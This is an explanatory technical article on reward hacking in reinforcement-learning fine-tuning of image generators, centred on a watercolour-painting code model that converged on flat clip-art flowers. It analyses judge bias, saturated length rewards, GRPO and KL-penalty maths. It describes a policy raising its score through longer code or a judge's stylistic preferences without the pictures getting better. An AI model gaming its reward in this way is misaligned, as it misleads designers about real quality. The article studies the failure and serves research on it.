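# How a Judge's Taste Becomes the Model's Style: Reward Hacking Through Reward-Model Preferences in Image Generation

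## What are the policy, the judge and the reward?

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning model raises its training score without getting better at what its designers wanted, or while getting worse at it. In image generation, the result is often a particular style. Developers now commonly add a late stage of training in which the generator makes pictures, an automatic judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring pictures become more common. If the score depends partly on how well a picture matches the request and partly, unintentionally, on how simple or saturated it is, training strengthens both the match and the unintended trait. A generator can end up producing a single look. In one 2026 watercolour project, every sample showed the same flat, clip-art flower.

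These terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores instead of examples to copy. The policy is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy. The reward is the number that training pushes up, and a judge is any model whose evaluation of an output is used to compute the reward.

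### One painting through the training loop

Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026), an open reproduction of a recipe by the designer Surya Narreddi, fully documents one loop. The policy is a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is prompted to write a JavaScript program that paints a peach hibiscus. The program may call ten of the 47 methods in p5.brush, a drawing library that simulates pigment bleeding into textured paper. One such program was 129 lines long. A browser without a screen runs the code to render the picture, which takes more than a minute.

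A gate (a set of automatic checks) then rejects programs that fail to compile, leave the canvas blank or use tricks to raise their score, such as writing text on the canvas. Two judges then score the remaining paintings. HPSv3, a network trained on human choices between images, does pointwise judging, which means it scores each painting on its own. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a general vision-language model, does pairwise judging, which means it compares two paintings and picks the better one. It compares each new painting with four from a reference pool of 178 machine-made paintings that one person had rated by hand. Each pair is shown in both orders, and the new painting's score is the share of comparisons it wins.

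The reward is a weighted sum of four scores. In the original mix, the weights are 0.60 for the pairwise judge, 0.30 for HPSv3, 0.05 for the gate and 0.05 for a small bonus for longer programs. Suppose a painting passes the gate, earns the full length bonus, wins five of its eight comparisons and gets 0.7 from HPSv3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its reward is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.625 + 0.30 × 0.7, or 0.685.

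The policy makes eight paintings per step. The algorithm compares their rewards and shifts the policy's weights to make the code that produced the higher-scoring paintings more probable. The policy gets back only one number per painting, not the image, and that number carries no information about why one hibiscus scored higher than another.

### Generators of pixels and generators of code

Most research on rewards for pictures concerns models that produce the image directly. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture matching the prompt remains. An autoregressive image model builds the picture as a sequence of small coded pieces, predicting each from the ones before, much as a language model predicts words. Either can serve as a policy because both define a distribution over pictures given a prompt. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025)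 describes training a diffusion model on a reward as shifting a pre-trained model's distribution towards pictures with higher reward.

The watercolour model belongs to another group, language models that write drawing code. They usually write JavaScript or SVG, a text format that describes a picture as a list of shapes, positions and colours. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen-2.5-7B to write SVG. The reward first checks that the code is valid, then uses vision encoders to compare the rendered picture with the request. A person can read such a program, edit a petal and run it again, which nobody can do with the inner steps of a diffusion model. The training loop is otherwise the same, and evidence from one group bears on the other. Some caution is needed, because an image model can alter any pixel, while a program can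 only do what its drawing commands allow.

### The judges

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) groups the judges by whether they are built on image-text encoders, multimodal language models, or outside tools such as object detectors.

CLIP is the best-known image-text encoder. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a caption, and the cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how well the picture and caption match. A picture can match its caption and still be bad, so several groups have fine-tuned CLIP on records of what people chose. The result is a reward model, a network that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which users typed a prompt and picked one of two pictures,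 and they fitted a model called PickScore to more than 580,000 of these choices. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected 798,090 choices from contractors for their model, HPSv2. The fine-tuning changes what the score measures. *Human Preference Score* (2023), which introduced the first HPS model, reports that the CLIP score depends more on how well the content matches the prompt, while the HPS score depends more on aesthetic quality.

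*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, and enlarged the dataset to 1.17 million comparisons. HPSv3 is still a reward model, because its standards come from human choices and a designer cannot change them by rewording an instruction.

Object detectors are narrower. Given the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", a detector such as Grounding DINO can find the bird, the scissors and their positions, but it doesn't measure how either of them looks.

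An instructed vision-language model judges images by written criteria. In the watercolour project, the pairwise judge had instructions to weigh bleeds, translucent washes and soft edges. Such a judge is easy to redirect by changing the text, but an instruction does not guarantee that the model can detect the quality described or that nothing else affects its verdict. Any of these judges can have a judge bias, which is a systematic difference in score caused by a feature the designer did not mean to reward.

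### From human choices to a score

People find it easier to choose between two pictures than to give one picture a mark out of ten, so the data for a reward model are mostly choices. The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $c$ and two pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$ with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, it sets the probability that people prefer the first at

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

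If two hibiscus paintings score 7 and 6, the difference is 1, and the formula gives the first a 73% chance of winning. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when the difference is 2.

Training fits the network to people's recorded choices. For each pair, the network scores both pictures, the formula converts the scores into a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the picture the person chose. If the person chose the painting with score 7, the loss is 0.31; if the person chose the other, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the network is correspondingly larger. Over hundreds of thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best reproduce the recorded choices. HPSv3 predicts a spread as well as a score for each picture, so that it can be less confident about doubtful pairs.

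The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 7 has meaning only in comparison with other scores. The data also don't record whether a picture won because of its petals, its colours or its composition. If the winning pictures also tended to be more saturated, a network can fit the data well by giving more saturated pictures higher scores.

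### From scores to an update

Many of the training runs in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect, and then measures each output against the estimate. GRPO drops that network and samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 of them in the original work, so that each output has the group's average as its yardstick. In the simplest version, which *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, the advantage of output $i$ is

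$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group. Four paintings with rewards of 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.6, so their advantages are −0.3, 0, +0.1 and +0.2. Training makes the first painting's code less probable and that of the last two more probable. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much a small difference counts.

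Two properties of GRPO matter for style. First, it scores each painting relative to its group, so the best of eight poor paintings still become more likely, while a group with identical rewards provides no training signal. Second, when the reward arrives only at the end, as it does for a finished painting, GRPO gives every token of the program the same advantage. If the painting beats the group average, the well-judged wash and the pointless brown circle in the corner both become more likely. It takes many groups to separate the features that raise the reward from those that happened to appear with them.

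Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it started. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the penalised objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

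The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$ over prompts $x$ and outputs $y$. The second is a penalty that measures how much more probable the policy's typical outputs have become than they were under the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. If $\beta$ is zero, only the reward guides the policy, and if $\beta$ is very large, the policy hardly learns. The penalty does not depend on quality, so it is the same for a move towards better watercolours as for an equal move towards clip art.

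### Rewards with and without a correct answer

GRPO was first used on mathematics, where a program can compare the policy's answer with the known one. For code, a program can run tests and see whether they pass. A policy can still exploit such rewards. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it, so a policy can earn full reward for a lucky guess. But two people who run the same tests get the same result, so they can usually settle a dispute about the reward.

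Only the gate and the length term in the watercolour reward are of this kind, and together they carry a tenth of the weight. The rest of the weight is on matters of taste, for which Hugging Face says "There is no correct answer."

The builders of reward models face the same difficulty when they collect their data. Wu and colleagues set no fixed standard for accepting annotators, and someone whose rankings disagreed with the checkers' could still be accepted if they explained their choices adequately. *Human Preference Score* found that, on pairs of pictures from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, people agreed with one another 63.5% of the time and with the HPS model 61.5% of the time. On the test set of Kirstain and colleagues, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for guessing. They call this superhuman, but the experts were the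 researchers' friends and colleagues, and they had to guess what a stranger had in mind when typing the prompt.

Reward models with these figures can still be useful, because a weak signal averaged over many pictures can separate good from bad. But the figures limit what a high score can establish. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that annotators judge under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. A policy that gets a perfect score from a reward model trained on these judgments has matched a kind of average of them, which may not fit any one person's idea of a good watercolour.

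### What counts as reward hacking

The reward measures a proxy for the true objective, which is what the designer wanted. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define reward hacking as when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true objective. In the typical course they sketch, the proxy and true rewards both rise at first, but later the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

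Their formal definition concerns pairs of reward functions. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that a change from one policy to the other is a gain by the first measure and a loss by the second. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the proxy pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner is worse off. If the proxy pays equally for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, no such reversal can occur. A proxy can therefore be incomplete and still safe, at least when the robot has only a few fixed plans to choose from. Once every random mixture of behaviour is open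 to the policy, Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair escapes hackability only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. No judge of pictures meets that standard. But hackability is a possibility and not a forecast: the proof makes no assumption about the path that training takes, and a particular run may stop well before the two measures part.

In everyday use, "reward hacking" has a looser meaning. Hong and colleagues, who also give the strict definition, use the term when a model exploits weaknesses in the reward to score higher without improving its pictures. In this sense, the true objective doesn't have to fall, only fail to rise with the score. Researchers working with pictures can often apply only the looser sense, because the strict one requires the designer to have said what they wanted and a separate measurement of it, such as fresh human ratings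 of paintings from several points in training. For example, if a flat flower outscores a loose, bleeding wash, the result is clearly worse for someone who asked for watercolour, but may be no worse for someone who only wanted a recognisable hibiscus.

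## What happened in the training run that painted clip-art flowers?

The clip-art flowers come from a project by the designer Surya Narreddi with Cameron Franz and Alex Wang. In *Training AI to Paint with Code*, Narreddi (2026) explains that he chose code so that people could edit the pictures without prompting again. He also wanted to learn how to do reinforcement learning on design tasks, where no rule separates right from wrong. Without such a rule, the design problem becomes choosing the judge's criteria. Narreddi writes that the model converges if the criteria are too rigid and drifts if they are too loose.

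In his training loop, which Hugging Face later reproduced, Qwen 3.5 35B wrote p5.brush code for a peach hibiscus. With the first version of the reward, the score levelled off near 0.65 and every rollout looked like the same flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals. A hibiscus does have five petals, so the policy had the subject right. The problems were flatness and sameness, which may have different causes.

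### The two rubrics

Narreddi calls the list of scores and weights that make up the reward a rubric. He used two of them, one after the other.

| Signal | Weight in first rubric | Weight in second rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Program compiles | 0.05 | 0.05, in one gate with brush use |
| Program uses p5.brush | 0.05 | in the gate above |
| Code length | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| HPSv3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Prompt adherence | 0.08 | none |
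| Recognisability | 0.10 | none |
| Aesthetics | 0.15 | none |
| Technique | 0.08 | none |
| Depth | 0.07 | none |
| Pairwise judge against reference paintings | none | 0.60 |

In the first rubric, the brush check confirmed that a program used p5.brush and not the plain drawing commands of p5.js, the library underneath it. It did not check how well the program used p5.brush, so a program could pass and still paint opaque petals with hardly any bleed. The length score rose gradually as programs grew towards a target of about 3,000 tokens. A council of two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, judged whether the picture matched the prompt. Four more judges scored recognisability, aesthetics, technique and depth. Judging was pointwise, with each picture scored on its own from zero to ten.

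Length had the largest weight, more than twice that of aesthetics, probably on the reasoning that an elaborate painting needs more code than a crude one. If all five vision-model judges raised their marks by one point out of ten, the reward rose by 0.048. If a program grew from half the target length to the full length, the reward rose by 0.16, assuming the ramp was linear. Early in training, writing more code was therefore worth as much as an improvement of more than three points from every judge.

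### Five judges that moved together

Narreddi looked at the nine scores separately and found what he took to be the fault. The prompt-adherence council and the four quality judges were, in his words, "measuring the same thing five times". Their scores correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that two judges' scores rise and fall in exact proportion.

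A standard calculation shows how little the extra judges added. Suppose that the scores of $n$ judges all have variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair of judges correlates at $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

The average of $m$ fully independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges to which the panel is equivalent:

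$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For five judges correlated at 0.9, $m$ is 5 divided by 4.6, or about 1.1. Across Narreddi's range of correlations, it falls from 1.14 to 1.04. The formula assumes equal weights, but using his actual weights changes the answer only in the third decimal place. Adding more judges of the same kind would not have helped, because at a correlation of 0.9 even an unlimited number of them is equivalent to no more than 1.11 independent judges.

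The calculation does not show whether the judges all measured the right thing. Five judges' scores would correlate just as strongly if the judges shared a mistake as if they all saw quality clearly. *rl verifier design*, an undated blog post about judging machine-made diagrams, argues that correlation among a judge's scores is an advantage because it shows that the judge is consistent and leaves fewer separate scores to exploit. That is a fair point when the shared part of the scores tracks what the designer wants, but otherwise averaging offers no protection, because it cancels only the errors that the judges make independently. A designer may also read too much into the labels, since a high mark for "depth" is no evidence of depth if it only repeats a general impression that the picture is acceptable.

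The correlations also depend on which paintings were included. Suppose one rollout in five shows no flower and gets zero from every judge. The rest average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judges' scores for them are uncorrelated. Across all the rollouts, any two judges' scores would still correlate at 0.88, because the judges agree about the failures. A figure in Narreddi's range could therefore come from judges that agree on whether a painting shows a flower but not at all on how well the flower is painted.

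### What the 0.65 contained

The other half of the diagnosis, Narreddi reports, is that the length score had saturated by step 30 and gave the policy no gradient afterwards. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each program's score, so once every program in a group gets the full 0.32 for length, those points still count toward the total but no longer affect training.

If the typical program compiled, used the brush library and earned the full length score, these would account for 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.32, or 0.42, of the 0.65 reward on the chart. Length alone would make up nearly half of the reward. The HPSv3 score and the five judges together would have contributed the remaining 0.23, about 40% of their possible 0.58.

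This calculation assumes that "saturated" means "earned in full". Narreddi mentions programs of 13,500 tokens, more than four times the target. If the ramp levelled off at 3,000 tokens, such programs earned full marks for length and could grow further without losing any. If it fell again above the target, they lost marks, and the other scores must have been higher than 40% to make up the total. With only half the length points, for instance, the pictures would have earned 0.39 of the 0.58, or 67%, meaning the judges scored the flat flowers fairly well.

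Narreddi also says that the pointwise scores came back compressed near zero, which is hard to reconcile with a total reward of 0.65. If all five judges had given zero, the reward could not have passed 0.52, even with full marks for everything else. To reach 0.65, the five needed a weighted average of at least 2.7 out of 10. He may have been describing an early stage of the run, or only some of the judges. Full marks for prompt adherence and recognisability are worth 0.18. Adding the 0.42 and half marks from HPSv3 gives exactly 0.65, even with zero for aesthetics, technique and depth. The real scores were surely less extreme, since scores that never change cannot correlate, but a reward of 0.65 is compatible with judges that scored the hibiscus as recognisable and badly painted.

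The account also contradicts itself about the reward curve. It says that the reward plateaued and stayed there, then three sentences later that it "kept going up" while the model's capabilities did not seem to improve. Both can be true of different parts of the run. While the length score was climbing, the total reward could rise by as much as 0.32 without any change in how the flowers looked, but after step 30 the length score had nothing more to add. A slow rise could also have come from fewer failures. This happened in one run of the open reproduction, documented in the model card HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-only*. The number of paintings with a reward under 0.3 fell from 33 to 11, while the best painting in each group barely changed. The average reward rose because the policy made fewer bad paintings, which anyone looking only at the good ones would have missed.

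### The claimed results of the second rubric

To fix this, Narreddi replaced marks out of ten with pairwise comparisons. In the second rubric, a judge compared each new painting with two from a pool he had rated by hand and chose the better hibiscus watercolour in each pair. He also reduced the length score to a pass-or-fail check worth 0.05 and tripled the weight of HPSv3, the only signal that had shown real variance in the first run.

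The pairwise score separates paintings much more widely. With two comparisons, a painting can win none, one or both, and each win adds 0.30 to the reward. Under the first rubric, five judges would have had to raise their marks by more than six points in total to add as much. The pairwise score also introduces chance, because Narreddi's diagram of the loop shows two references drawn for each rollout, so paintings in the same group can be compared with different references. For a painting that beats half the pool, the random draw gives the reward a standard deviation of about 0.21. This noise averages out over many groups, provided that the judge's choices carry some information about quality.

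He reports that the next run, with the same base model and training data, reached the old plateau three times faster and kept climbing past it. The code also shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000, so he concludes that winning compositions did not need verbose code.

The comparison of speeds is weak evidence, because a reward of 0.65 means something different under each rubric. According to the card for another run of the reproduction, HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-judge-led*, absolute rewards are not comparable across reward mixes. For example, a flat flower that earned 0.65 under the first rubric and got half marks from HPSv3 would start with 0.25 under the second, made up of 0.10 for the two checks and 0.15 from HPSv3. Its reward would stay at 0.25 if it lost both comparisons, but the same picture would get 0.85 if the judge happened to like flat flowers and it won both. A curve that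 rises from 0.25 to 0.85 could therefore mean that the flowers became more painterly or that the policy found what this judge likes.

Passing 0.65 under the second rubric could be the more impressive result. A policy that gets half marks from HPSv3 has to win two thirds of its comparisons against paintings Narreddi had picked as good, which would be a real achievement if the judge chooses as he would. To find out, he could have scored saved paintings from the first run under the second rubric, or shown people paintings from both runs without saying which run each came from.

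The shorter code has a simpler explanation than the one he gives. The first rubric rewarded length heavily and the second hardly at all, so shorter programs would be expected whatever the paintings looked like. The second rubric also changed the form of the question, added a standard of comparison, and tripled the weight on HPSv3. Because all these changes were made at once, the result can't show which of them worked.

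### Did the judges favour clip art?

The model may have painted clip art because its judges preferred it, meaning that they would score a flat hibiscus higher than a painterly one that was otherwise equally good. The evidence for this is that the model ended up painting flat flowers after being trained on these judges.

The flowers could have come out alike without any preference for flatness, so their sameness isn't evidence of one. Hugging Face found that the paintings within each of its three runs also looked alike. Rewards were rising in those runs, and each used a different mix of judges. Its explanation is that a policy trained on a single subject, and rewarded for matching one kind of flower, learns to paint that flower. A policy can converge on a loose, wet wash as easily as on clip art, so we still need to explain why Narreddi's first run converged on something flat.

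The judges could have preferred clip art even though the pictures earned only 40% of the available marks. GRPO uses only the differences within a group, so training would still favor a flat flower that scored 2 out of 10 over a painterly one that scored 1. But the low marks are also compatible with a preference for painterly pictures that never appeared, or with no preference at all.

Perhaps, then, the judges scored flat and painterly work alike. This fits Narreddi's remark that HPSv3 alone showed real variance, since judges that give every flower about the same score will leave the policy where it is. If a language model's easiest way to draw a hibiscus in code is five rounded shapes around a centre, it will keep drawing that. The scores can't have been independent noise, because they were highly correlated. They may have moved together because all five judges separated flowers from failed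 renders, as in the example above, or because they shared some passing impression. Neither would have helped the policy choose between a flat petal and a translucent one.

HPSv3 may have been similarly insensitive. In a run of the reproduction that gave it 0.90 of the weight, Hugging Face observed that more pigment no longer raised its score once a painting had petals around a centre and a stem. HPSv3 had a weight of only 0.10 in Narreddi's first rubric, but it could still have had as much influence as the five judges, because a score's influence within a group depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. If the standard deviation was 0.15 for HPSv3 and 0.03 for the judges' combined score, both the HPSv3 score and the judges' combined score would have contributed about 0.015.

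A judge whose scores are compressed near zero, unlike an indifferent one, may be able to tell that one wash is better than another and still give both a 1, because both are poor on its scale and it scores in whole points. Any improvement too small to earn a 2 then goes unrewarded. Compression is the only explanation that Narreddi reports directly, and it was his reason for switching to pairwise judging. How much harm it did depends on details of the trainer. The original form of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking all the rewards by the same factor would not change the update, and gaps of 0.01 would have the same effect as gaps of 0.1. But if eight paintings have identical scores, rescaling cannot recover which was best, and if their scores differ only by the judge's noise, rescaling enlarges the noise.

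All of this assumes that the policy produced some painterly flowers for the judges to compare, since GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples. Suppose that one program in a thousand painted a convincing watercolour. With groups of eight, the size that Hugging Face used, 200 steps produce 1,600 paintings, of which one or two would be convincing. Even judges with perfect taste could do little with so few. They could still lead the policy there gradually by rewarding slightly softer edges each time, but compressed marks would hide those small steps. So rare sampling and compression could together have produced the flat flowers, even if no judge preferred them. The base model can paint watercolours in code, though, because Hugging Face trained the same model and describes the results of one of its runs as convincing watercolours.

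The remaining possible cause is the trainer. Hugging Face also had flat reward curves, which three changes to the reward pipeline did not fix and a change of trainer settings did. Narreddi's trainer is unlikely to have been completely inert, because his length score rose until it saturated, so the policy was responding to the reward. But the learning rate could have shrunk too quickly. The policy would then have learned the easy lesson about length in the first steps, and the rate would have been too low for it to learn the harder one about paint. The success of the second run argues against this if the trainer settings stayed the same. However, Narreddi says only that the base model and training data did, and Hugging Face notes that his implementation is unpublished.

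The published evidence therefore rules out only the extreme explanations: that the judges' marks were pure independent noise, that the base model couldn't produce watercolour, and that the trainer learned nothing. Of the remaining explanations, a weak signal has the best support, because Narreddi directly observed the compressed marks and the saturated length score. The judges may also have preferred clip art, but nobody has shown this in this run. That would take a paired test in which the judges score flat and painterly versions of the same flower.

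### Does a stall count as reward hacking?

The strict definition of reward hacking from Skalse and colleagues requires the proxy to rise while the true objective falls. On the plainest reading of Narreddi's account, neither the reward nor the flowers changed after step 30. This part of the run was a failure of the training signal, since a policy that has stopped gaining reward is not exploiting anything.

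The first 30 steps are a better candidate for reward hacking. The policy was gaining reward for longer programs, perhaps a good deal of it, and if the extra code made its flowers no better, this was reward hacking in the looser sense. *Countdown-Code* uses a similar definition, in which a model overoptimises the proxy without genuinely solving the task. Because the true reward is often difficult or impossible to compute, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues built a mathematical environment in which they could measure both whether the tests passed and whether the answer was right. The watercolour run had no equivalent of the second measurement. Reward hacking in the strict sense also requires the flowers to have become worse, which depends on what the policy painted at the start. The run meets that definition if the first rollouts included a few loose, bleeding washes that training then eliminated,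 but not if the flowers were flat from the first step.

The answer also depends on the true objective. If Narreddi only wanted one good hibiscus, a run that ends with the same mediocre hibiscus it started with hasn't made the policy worse. But his worry about convergence suggests he also wanted variety. In that case, a policy that began with a range of flowers and ended with one did get worse, even if that one was as good as the average of the rest.

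It is easier to settle whether the first rubric was hackable in the formal sense of Skalse and colleagues, because the answer doesn't depend on the judges' taste. The definition requires only two policies that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite orders. Suppose one program of 2,000 tokens, about the length of those that did well in the second run, painted a fine watercolour, and another of 3,000 tokens painted a flat flower. If the length ramp was a straight line up to its target, the watercolour earned about 0.11 less for length. To make that up, it needed marks more than two points higher from all five judges, but by Narreddi's account they were giving nearly everything a score close to zero.

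## How does a small preference in the judge take over the policy's style?

Suppose a judge scores clip-art pictures 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than equally good pictures in other styles. A designer reading a few hundred scores could easily miss this, since scores within a single style may vary by more than that. Training on these scores can still produce a policy that generates almost nothing but clip art.

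To see how, write the judge's score for a picture $y$ as

$$r(y) = q(y) + b\,s(y)$$

where $q$ is the picture's quality, $s$ is 1 for clip art and 0 for everything else, and $b$ is the style bonus, here 0.1. A real judge's bias may not be a fixed sum, but this form makes the effect easy to calculate.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Written out for a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective, with $\beta$ again as the weight of the penalty, is

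$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The probabilities must sum to one, so making one picture more likely makes others less likely. At the maximum, no such trade can improve the objective, which means that its derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ is the same number $k$ for every picture:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = k$$

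Solving for $\pi(y)$, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does with a Lagrange multiplier, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability of a picture is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. This is called exponential tilting. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had the result by 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

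Let $p_0$ be the share of clip art in the starting model's pictures and $p^*$ its share at the optimum. If quality varies in the same way within both styles, it cancels out of the comparison between them, leaving

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{b}{\beta}\right)$$

The odds of clip art grow by a factor that depends only on the bonus and the penalty. If clip art starts at 10% of samples, its odds are 1 to 9, and a bonus of 0.1 has these effects:

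| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of clip art | Rise in mean reward from the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.035 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% | 0.084 |

In the last row, the share of painterly pictures falls from 90% before training to about 5% afterwards, yet the bonus raises the mean reward by only 0.084. The reward can never rise by more than the bonus, however completely the style changes.

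*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to find the penalty at which two outputs become equally likely. For the two styles, this penalty is $\beta = 0.1/\log 9$, or about 0.046. With any smaller penalty, most of the outputs are clip art. At the value of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, clip art would make up 58% of them. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely outputs more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

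The penalty is weak here because a change of style produces only a small KL divergence. If clip art goes from 10% of pictures to all of them, each clip-art picture becomes ten times as probable, and the divergence is $\log 10$, or 2.3. At a $\beta$ of 0.02, the penalty is 0.046, while the reward rises by 0.09. The penalty would be much larger for a style that the starting model almost never produced.

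GX-Chen and colleagues also note that some implementations of GRPO may have accidentally penalised the divergence in the opposite direction, from the policy to the reference model. The optimum then follows a different formula. With the same numbers, it gives clip-art shares of 32%, 59% and 82% for the last three rows of the table, which is lower than the table's figure at the weakest penalty but higher at the other two.

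The calculation assumed equal quality in both styles. If the painterly pictures are better by 0.04 and the judge's scores reflect this, only 0.06 of the bonus remains to shift the policy towards clip art. As $\beta$ approaches zero, average quality stops mattering, because the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring pictures. A biased judge then still yields good watercolours if it scores the best painterly picture the policy can produce more than 0.1 higher for quality than the best clip art.

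Tilting does not change the relative probabilities of pictures with equal rewards, so a policy whose output is 94% clip art could still produce many different clip-art flowers. In practice it may produce only a few. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers networks that cannot represent the tilted distribution exactly. With a small $\beta$, any gain in reward outweighs closeness to the starting model, and the highest-scoring policies such a network can represent tend to concentrate on a handful of outputs. The network's limits can therefore explain part of why the pictures look alike, while the judge's preference can explain why they look flat.

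### How a style spreads during training

The optimum shows where training would end if it ran perfectly. How long the policy takes to get there depends on how often it already produces the style. Give the policy one adjustable number $\theta$, the logarithm of the odds of clip art, so that its share is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Leaving out the penalty, the average bonus is $pb$, and its gradient is

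$$\frac{d(pb)}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,b$$

$p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when a style makes up 50% of samples and 0.0099 when it makes up 1%, so for the same bonus, the log-odds of the rarer style grow about 25 times more slowly. If clip art takes 100 steps to go from 10% of samples to half, it would take about 800 steps to get there from 1% and about 7,600 from 0.1%. Most of that time passes while the style is still rare, so someone looking at a few samples now and then would see almost no change for most of the run, followed by a rapid switch.

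Trainers do not all follow the plain gradient. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) extends the formula to any number of alternatives and notes that a different method, natural gradient ascent, leads to the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. In that equation, the share itself grows at the rate $p(1-p)b$. The log-odds then rise at a constant speed, and getting from 1% to half takes only about twice as long as getting there from 10%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO in this second way and adds the pull of the KL penalty,

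$$-\beta\,p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

If the bonus is the only reward, growth and pull balance when the log-odds have risen by $b/\beta$, the same optimum as before. The two idealisations differ in how long a rare style remains rare, but in both it gains share slowly at first.

These equations describe averages, but a trainer works with samples. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) gives the chance that a style with share $p$ appears at least once in a group of $G$ outputs as $1-(1-p)^G$. In a group of eight, that chance is 57% for a style with a 10% share, 8% for a 1% share, and 0.8% for a 0.1% share. If the style does not appear, the group contains no information about the bonus. The policy can therefore learn a style it does not yet sample only through intermediate pictures that it does sample.

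A rare style is at a disadvantage even when the judge has no preference. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, among equally correct solutions, the likelier ones receive larger updates, and unsampled ones lose probability as the others gain it. The same happens with styles. Suppose a starting model paints a flat flower 30% of the time, one in loose wash 3% of the time, and no flower the other 67%. The judge gives every flower 0.6 and every failure zero. Under the plain gradient, with one adjustable number for each kind of output, the flat flower's number at first rises ten times as fast as the wash's. By the time failures have fallen to 5%, about 93% of the pictures are flat flowers and less than 2% are washes, so the ratio between them has grown from 10 to 1 to about 57 to 1.

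This effect comes from the path training takes rather than from the objective. Exponential tilting and the replicator equation would both keep the ratio at 10 to 1, because the two styles have equal rewards. The plain gradient is too simple to describe a network with billions of shared weights, so the exact figures don't predict how one would behave. But the direction of the effect is relevant to the clip-art flowers in Narreddi's run. If the base model mostly drew flat petals, training could have made nearly all of them flat even if flatness had no effect on the judges' scores.

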